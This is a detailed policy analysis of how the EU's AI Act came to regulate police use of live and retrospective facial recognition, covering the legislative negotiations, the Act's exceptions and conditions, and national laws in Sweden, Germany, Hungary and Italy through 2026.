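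Participants in the workshop that Christakis and Becuywe describe, including Commission officials and police, also gave a constitutional reason. They argued that member states, rather than the EU, should decide whether to ban police use, because member states have kept most of their powers over policing and all of their responsibility for national security. This explains why the Commission let each country choose, but it is less convincing as a reason why the EU could not ban the practice outright, because a ban with three exceptions also limits what national police may do. The Commission based that ban on the EU's power over data protection, and a full ban could have had the same basis.

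### Parliament asks for a moratorium

In October 2021, Parliament debated a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal justice. Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian Social Democrat who drafted it, described people being arrested by police after a false match. Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, answered that the EU did not have to choose between fundamental rights and human lives. *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021) reports that she pointed to the quick arrest that July of the suspected killers of Peter R. de Vries, a Dutch journalist, which she credited to smart digital technology. In the remarks Rogal reports, she did not say that facial recognition had found the suspects, so the example is weak support for live scanning of crowds.

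The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, thought the text went too far. Tom Vandenkendelaere, one of its Belgian members, warned against rejecting the good along with the bad. Agence Europe's *MEPs vote in plenary on use of artificial intelligence by police* reported that some of the group's members tried to delete the call for a ban on mass biometric surveillance, but Parliament rejected their amendments. On 6 October Parliament adopted the resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions (Pingen, 2021, *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing*). All but seven of the EPP's members voted against it.

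News reports and press releases again spoke of a ban, but the resolution was more complicated. The European Parliament (2021) asked for three different things:

- a permanent ban on automated recognition of gait, voice, DNA and other features besides faces in publicly accessible spaces;
- a moratorium on police use of facial recognition to identify people, except victims of crime;
- a ban on processing biometric data for law enforcement where this leads to mass surveillance in public places.

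The moratorium was to last until the technical standards respected fundamental rights, the results were free of bias, the law provided strict safeguards and democratic control, and there was evidence that the technology was necessary and proportionate. Requiring this evidence put the burden of proof on the police, which the Commission had not done when it rejected a full ban. The moratorium also covered recorded footage, unlike the Commission's ban.

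Parliament was thus stricter about gait recognition than about facial recognition, which was much more widespread. This may be because few police forces had a gait recognition system to defend. The resolution also leaves unclear how much facial recognition would remain banned after the moratorium, because nobody had defined mass surveillance.

### France and the Council

The member states' governments were negotiating their own version of the Act in the Council, where France chaired the meetings in the first half of 2022. In April, France circulated changes that would have made biometric surveillance in public easier to deploy and reduced the authorities' transparency duties, as Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence* reported.

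The governments agreed on their position on 6 December 2022. They kept the ban on police use of live facial recognition but widened the exceptions, for instance to cover threats to critical infrastructure. They also exempted AI used for national security, defence and military purposes from the whole law.

Much of what is known about how they reached and defended this position comes from *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), published by the journalism group Investigate Europe. The article is based on an analysis of more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors and on interviews with people who took part in the negotiations.

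According to the minutes of 18 November 2022, France's representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted it to cover any authority acting for national security, including the police, and not just the armed forces. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. France was the most outspoken of these nine countries, which together have about 43% of the EU's population. They could have blocked the Act, since countries with more than 35% of the population can block a law in the Council.

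A year later the ambassadors discussed the crimes for which police could use live facial recognition. France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted a longer list. Greece asked for an explicit exemption for prisons and border zones. France also wrote to the Council on 24 November 2023 that police must be able to search for people by signs of a religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, when those people were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

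Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police can now monitor demonstrations freely if they cite national security. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer they interviewed, disagrees, because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights where the AI Act doesn't apply. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told them that the EU's Court of Justice reads the national security exception narrowly and has applied EU law to private companies that work for security services. A government could therefore lose in court if it used the exception for ordinary policing, though perhaps only years after the surveillance.

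These documents record lobbying by governments, including what ambassadors asked for and when. They are much better evidence than the meeting dates that people have used to blame companies for the end of the moratorium in 2020. Police forces also pressed for exemptions and have claimed credit for many of those in the Act, according to Statewatch's *EU's secretive "security AI" plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report*.

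Company lobbying was partly about other rules. After Parliament's vote in June 2023, the industry association DigitalEurope complained about extra assessments and legal uncertainty for developers, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. Companies later obtained a clause that lets them judge in some cases whether their own product is high-risk. Government and commercial interests did overlap on 15 November 2023, when the French delegation warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the EU did not allow wider use of the technologies. The published minutes do not show that a company had asked the delegation to make this argument.

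### Parliament's full ban and the December 2023 deal

Parliament adopted its own version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Some members had tried to change the rules on biometrics in the weeks before the vote, but the ban survived. The ban covered all live remote identification in public spaces, by anyone, and most retrospective identification, according to an EDRi statement that EUbusiness published. Police could still identify people in recorded footage when investigating serious crimes, if a court agreed.

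This was close to what the data protection authorities had asked for two years earlier, and much stricter than the 2021 resolution. Members were voting on the whole law, so the large majority doesn't show how many wanted the ban. Amnesty International UK welcomed the vote and warned that legalising such systems would set "an alarming and far-reaching precedent".

Parliament and the Council now had to agree on one text, with the Commission mediating. The final round began on 6 December 2023 and lasted about a day and a half. An official in the room told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators were exhausted and only reached the prohibitions at six in the morning, after a night of talks on other matters.

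Parliament gave up the full ban. Police would be able to identify people live in cases similar to those the Commission had proposed, and to search recorded footage under separate conditions. Shops and stadiums were again outside the prohibition. In return, the list of crimes shrank from 32 to 16, despite the requests for a longer list, and Parliament secured other bans, such as one on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The official also counted it as a success that an independent national authority would have to approve the systems, though the Commission had already proposed this for live facial recognition in 2021.

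The governments were in a stronger bargaining position because, if the talks had failed, there would have been no ban on police use at all and the Law Enforcement Directive would have continued to apply. France could accept that outcome more easily than the members of Parliament who wanted a ban. Time was also short, because Spain, which chaired the Council, wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024, in which many expected the far right to gain seats, and before Hungary took over the chair that July. A source in Parliament who had worked on the negotiations said the fight over national security was "one of the toughest" and that Parliament's side had lost it.

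## What the AI Act lets police do, and how states have used it

The AI Act's ban on live identification by police, in Article 5(1)(h), took effect on 2 February 2025. The Act lists this among its prohibited practices, but in effect the ban is closer to a licensing scheme. Police may identify people live only if their member state has passed a law allowing it for certain purposes, and a judge or an independent authority must approve each use.

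Lawmakers gave their reasons in *Recital 32* of the Act's preamble. They called live identification "particularly intrusive" because it can affect much of the population and make people feel constantly watched, which may keep them away from demonstrations. They also mentioned biased errors and the lack of time to check a live match.

### What the ban covers

The ban applies only to identification that is real-time, remote, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement.

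Under the Act, facial recognition is real-time if the system captures and matches a face without significant delay. Short delays still count as real-time, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. Under the Commission's guidelines, which the law firm Freshfields dates to 4 February 2025, a delay is significant once the person has probably left the place. A match that reaches an officer a minute after someone passes a ticket barrier is therefore real-time, but a search of the recording the next morning is not. At a demonstration, where people stay for hours, even a search that takes an hour could count as real-time. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the EU's Court of Justice may interpret the term differently.

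A system is remote if it identifies people without their active involvement, which leaves out passport gates.

Publicly accessible spaces include private property and places that require a ticket, such as stadiums and cinemas. Prisons and border control areas do not count, roughly as Greece had asked during the negotiations.

Law enforcement covers work by police and prosecutors, and by anyone acting on their behalf. The ban therefore applies to a railway company that scans passengers because the police asked it to, but not to one that scans them for its own purposes. It also covers only use, so companies may still sell such systems to the police, as WilmerHale's *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) points out.

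Denmark and Ireland are partly or wholly outside these rules. The EU based the rules on its power over data protection, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. Denmark has a treaty opt-out from rules made under that power where they concern police work, and Ireland has a similar but narrower one.

### The exceptions

Police may use live identification where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

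- to search for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
- to find or identify someone suspected of one of 16 types of crime, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

Under the Act's wording, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a terrorist threat need only be "genuine and foreseeable", while a threat of other violence must be imminent. A police force could argue that an attack on a large Christmas market is foreseeable every year. Whether that would be enough depends on how much specific evidence the approving authority demands.

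The exception for suspects is narrower than the Commission had proposed. The 16 types of crime it covers include terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery, but not fraud or ordinary theft.

Under all three exceptions, police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, not to identify everyone in a crowd. The cameras still scan everyone.

### The conditions

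A national law may allow all three purposes or only some, and may set stricter conditions than the EU's. The member state must send the law to the Commission within 30 days.

The police must then assess how the system would affect fundamental rights and register it in an EU database. The quality of these assessments is uncertain. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported in December 2025 that many organisations that develop or use high-risk AI did not know how to assess its effects on rights.

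A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance, and its decision is binding. The approval must limit the time, area and people sought to what is strictly necessary. In an urgent case, police may start at once but must apply for approval within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on a match. The Agency for Fundamental Rights pointed out a good reason for such a rule in 2019: the software returns only a probability that two pictures show the same person. The police must also report each use to two national authorities, one for AI and one for data protection. Those authorities send annual reports to the Commission, which publishes combined figures that show how often police use the technology but not necessarily where.

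### Searches of recorded footage

The Act classes retrospective identification as high-risk and allows it under looser rules. It does not require a special national law, and police can search in connection with any crime, including shoplifting. They need approval for a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, but can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start. An administrative authority can give approval even if it is not independent, as long as its decision is binding and a court can review it.

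Police don't need approval when they first identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. If a camera films a robbery, for example, officers can run the robber's face through a database. They do need approval when they already know whom they want and search other recordings for that person. The Act bans untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of a crime or a missing person. States may set stricter rules, as they may for live identification.

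These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Padella's *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (2026). Antigone, an Italian association that campaigns on criminal justice, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. The rules on retrospective searches are postponed too, because they are among the duties of users of high-risk systems. Until then, the Law Enforcement Directive and national law govern police searches of recordings.

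The prohibition on live use appears to have survived the amendments unchanged. Three days after they took effect, a Commission spokesperson described facial recognition in public spaces as a prohibited practice. The next day, *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* (Magenta, 2026) listed the same three groups of exceptions. Police who want to use live identification still need an impact assessment because Article 5 requires one.

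### One camera under three texts

Suppose that police want to find a named man at a railway station, and connect its cameras to facial recognition software. He is suspected of armed robbery. Later the railway company uses the same cameras for its own purposes, to spot people it has barred from the station. The leaked draft, the published White Paper and the Act treat these cases differently:

| Text | Police look for the suspect | The company looks for people it has barred |
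|---|---|---|
| Draft of December 2019, if its ban had become law | Banned, unless a court allowed it under the security exception | Banned for three to five years |
| White Paper of February 2020 | Allowed if data protection law permits it and the system meets the high-risk requirements | The same |
| AI Act | Banned, unless national law allows it and a court or independent authority approves | Not banned by the Act, but subject to the GDPR and, from December 2027, the high-risk requirements |

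The police would have needed a court's approval for their search under either the draft or the Act, and might well have got it. The Act defines much more precisely when such a search is allowed, and would rule it out if the man were a pickpocket, whereas the draft set no minimum for the seriousness of the crime. The draft was far stricter than the Act on the railway company.

The GDPR closes part of that gap. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million for scanning customers' faces to identify people courts had barred from its shops. But a data protection authority usually acts after a company has installed its cameras, and a national parliament can pass a law permitting such uses. A moratorium would have barred every company from such uses in advance.

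Italy has had a moratorium much like the leaked one since 2021. It bars public authorities and private companies from using facial recognition cameras in public places, but police may use them if the data protection authority approves. Rete Diritti Umani Digitali (2026), a network of digital rights groups, reported that parliament extended the moratorium in early 2026 to 31 December 2027. The extension brings its length to six years, longer than the Commission's officials had in mind. The exception for police has become the main subject of dispute.

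### Sweden, Germany and France

Sweden's parliament passed a law on live identification that was due to take effect on 1 July 2026. It largely follows the Act, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. A court must give permission, and use must be "absolutely necessary". In some respects the law is stricter than the Act requires. Police may search for a missing person only if they believe the person has been the victim of a crime, whereas the Act covers anyone who is missing.

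Under the less strict urgent procedure, police can start a search without permission if, for example, a suspect might commit more crimes or leave the country, and then apply to the court within 24 hours. Many people wanted for serious crimes could meet that condition, so the courts may often decide only after a search has begun. The privacy authority that once fined a municipality for using facial recognition in a school will supervise the police.

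The law came as Sweden was struggling with gang violence. Shootings had killed 23 bystanders and wounded 30 in three years. Live identification could help police find a known gunman before he shoots again, a situation close to the emergency governments cited when negotiating the Act. It would help less against someone police do not yet suspect.

In December 2024, the German state of Hesse gave its police the power to use live facial recognition. They started using it around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025, on a judge's order. Seehofer's plan for stations across the country had not gone ahead, but Hesse could act on its own because German states are responsible for most policing.

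France was more cautious at home than in Brussels. Its 2023 law for the Paris Olympics let police use software to detect abandoned bags or sudden crowd movements, but explicitly excluded facial recognition.

### Hungary and Budapest Pride

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's child protection law, which restricts the portrayal of homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was the Budapest Pride march. Parliament also let police use facial recognition to identify people who commit any petty offence, including taking part in a banned march, which was punishable by a fine of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). The government said it was protecting children.

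European Digital Rights and the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argued that this breached the AI Act. Their argument about the exceptions was well founded, because joining a banned march is not one of the 16 crimes and does not carry four years in prison, and the Hungarian law did not require a judge to approve each search.

It was harder to show that the identification happened in real time. Hungarian police send still pictures to a forensic institute, which compares them with official photographs. If the police send the pictures the day after a march, Article 5 does not apply. The groups replied that the institute could return a match while the march was still going on. Under the guidelines' interpretation of delay, that would probably count as real-time identification.

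The law was open to challenge even if police waited until after a march to identify people. Identifying people to fine them €500 for marching seems unlikely to meet the Law Enforcement Directive's test of strict necessity. In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in July 2023, Moscow police had used facial recognition to identify a man who staged a peaceful solo protest in the metro, and the European Court of Human Rights found that they had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. The court applied the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country.

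A very large crowd joined the march on 28 June 2025, and the police later announced that they would not act against participants. Because the marchers were not fined, they had no fine to challenge in court.

### Italy's decree

Italian police had wanted live identification for years. Their SARI Real Time system was to compare passing faces with a watchlist. In 2021 the country's data protection authority found that the system had no legal basis and would allow a form of mass surveillance, as IAPP's *Garante does not favor use of Sari Real Time system* (2021) reports.

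A system at Rome's Olimpico stadium had a similar fate. After a crime, its software could compare one person's face with those of all the spectators. Matteo Piantedosi, the interior minister, assured senators in March 2025 that the software respected privacy law. The data protection authority challenged it a little over two months afterwards, and the ministry suspended its use, according to the investigative outlet IrpiMedia.

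On 24 June 2026 the government sent parliament a draft decree on police use of AI to supply the missing law (Camera dei Deputati, *Atto del Governo n. 418*, 2026). Piantedosi promised "No blanket 'Big Brother' surveillance", Cimmarusti reported in the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition: what the majority intends to do and what the EU rules are* describes three situations that the draft distinguished. A prosecutor could authorise live identification to prevent specific threats or to find missing people and victims. In a criminal case, a judge would decide. At stadiums and large events, police could store biometric data from the entrances for seven days and search it after a crime, needing approval only from an officer appointed by the local police chief.

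The government tried to speed the decree through on 29 July. Opposition parties spoke of a police state and objected above all to storing biometric data before anyone had committed a crime. The next day, the Commission's spokesperson called the ban "clear" but did not mention the exceptions and declined to judge the Italian text in advance. Italian newspapers treated this as a rebuke. Forza Italia, a party in the governing coalition, also wanted stronger safeguards, and its objection held up a committee vote.

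Ministers approved a revised decree on 4 August. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reported that it kept the basic scheme but added safeguards. Police could still keep images from squares, stadiums and marches for seven days, but could no longer run biometric processing on them before a crime was committed, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). This at least partly met the opposition's main objection. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said that the machine "decides nothing" and that AI only assists investigators.

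Only the prosecutor decides whether police may use live facial recognition preventively, according to Cimmarusti (2026), in *Facial recognition: the Government's decree is delayed*. The newspaper also reports a "double check" by prosecutor and judge, but this does not mean that both must approve each search. The authorisation must name the people sought and define the area. It can last 15 days and be extended by another 15. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that search.

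A prosecutor, unlike a judge, may not be independent enough to give this approval. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Estonian phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation cannot also authorise access to the data. Italian prosecutors do not answer to the government, and preventive searches happen before there is a case to prosecute, so the Italian rule might still be lawful.

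The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2021 that exceptions could add up to permanent surveillance. A 30-day permit for one station would let police scan everyone there for a month, and a new threat could justify another permit.

Italy's data protection authority had backed the draft on 14 July, on conditions. The decree orders police to delete data they collect without valid authorisation, except for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis", and one condition was that the law define those cases. The exception has some support in the AI Act's preamble, which says that police need not delete material they acquired lawfully under other laws. An ordinary security recording that would have existed anyway is a reasonable example. But the government did not list the cases, so police could try to apply the exception to images that only the unlawful search produced. Cimmarusti reports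 that this dispute was one reason for a delay in publishing the decree, which was still not in the Official Gazette on 10 September.

On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that Italy had deployed the technology and that the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights was monitoring the effects on privacy. The decree is the obvious legal basis, but only if it had been published and was in force when police began using the technology. If police started before then, the Act's exceptions did not apply to them, even if a prosecutor had approved each search.
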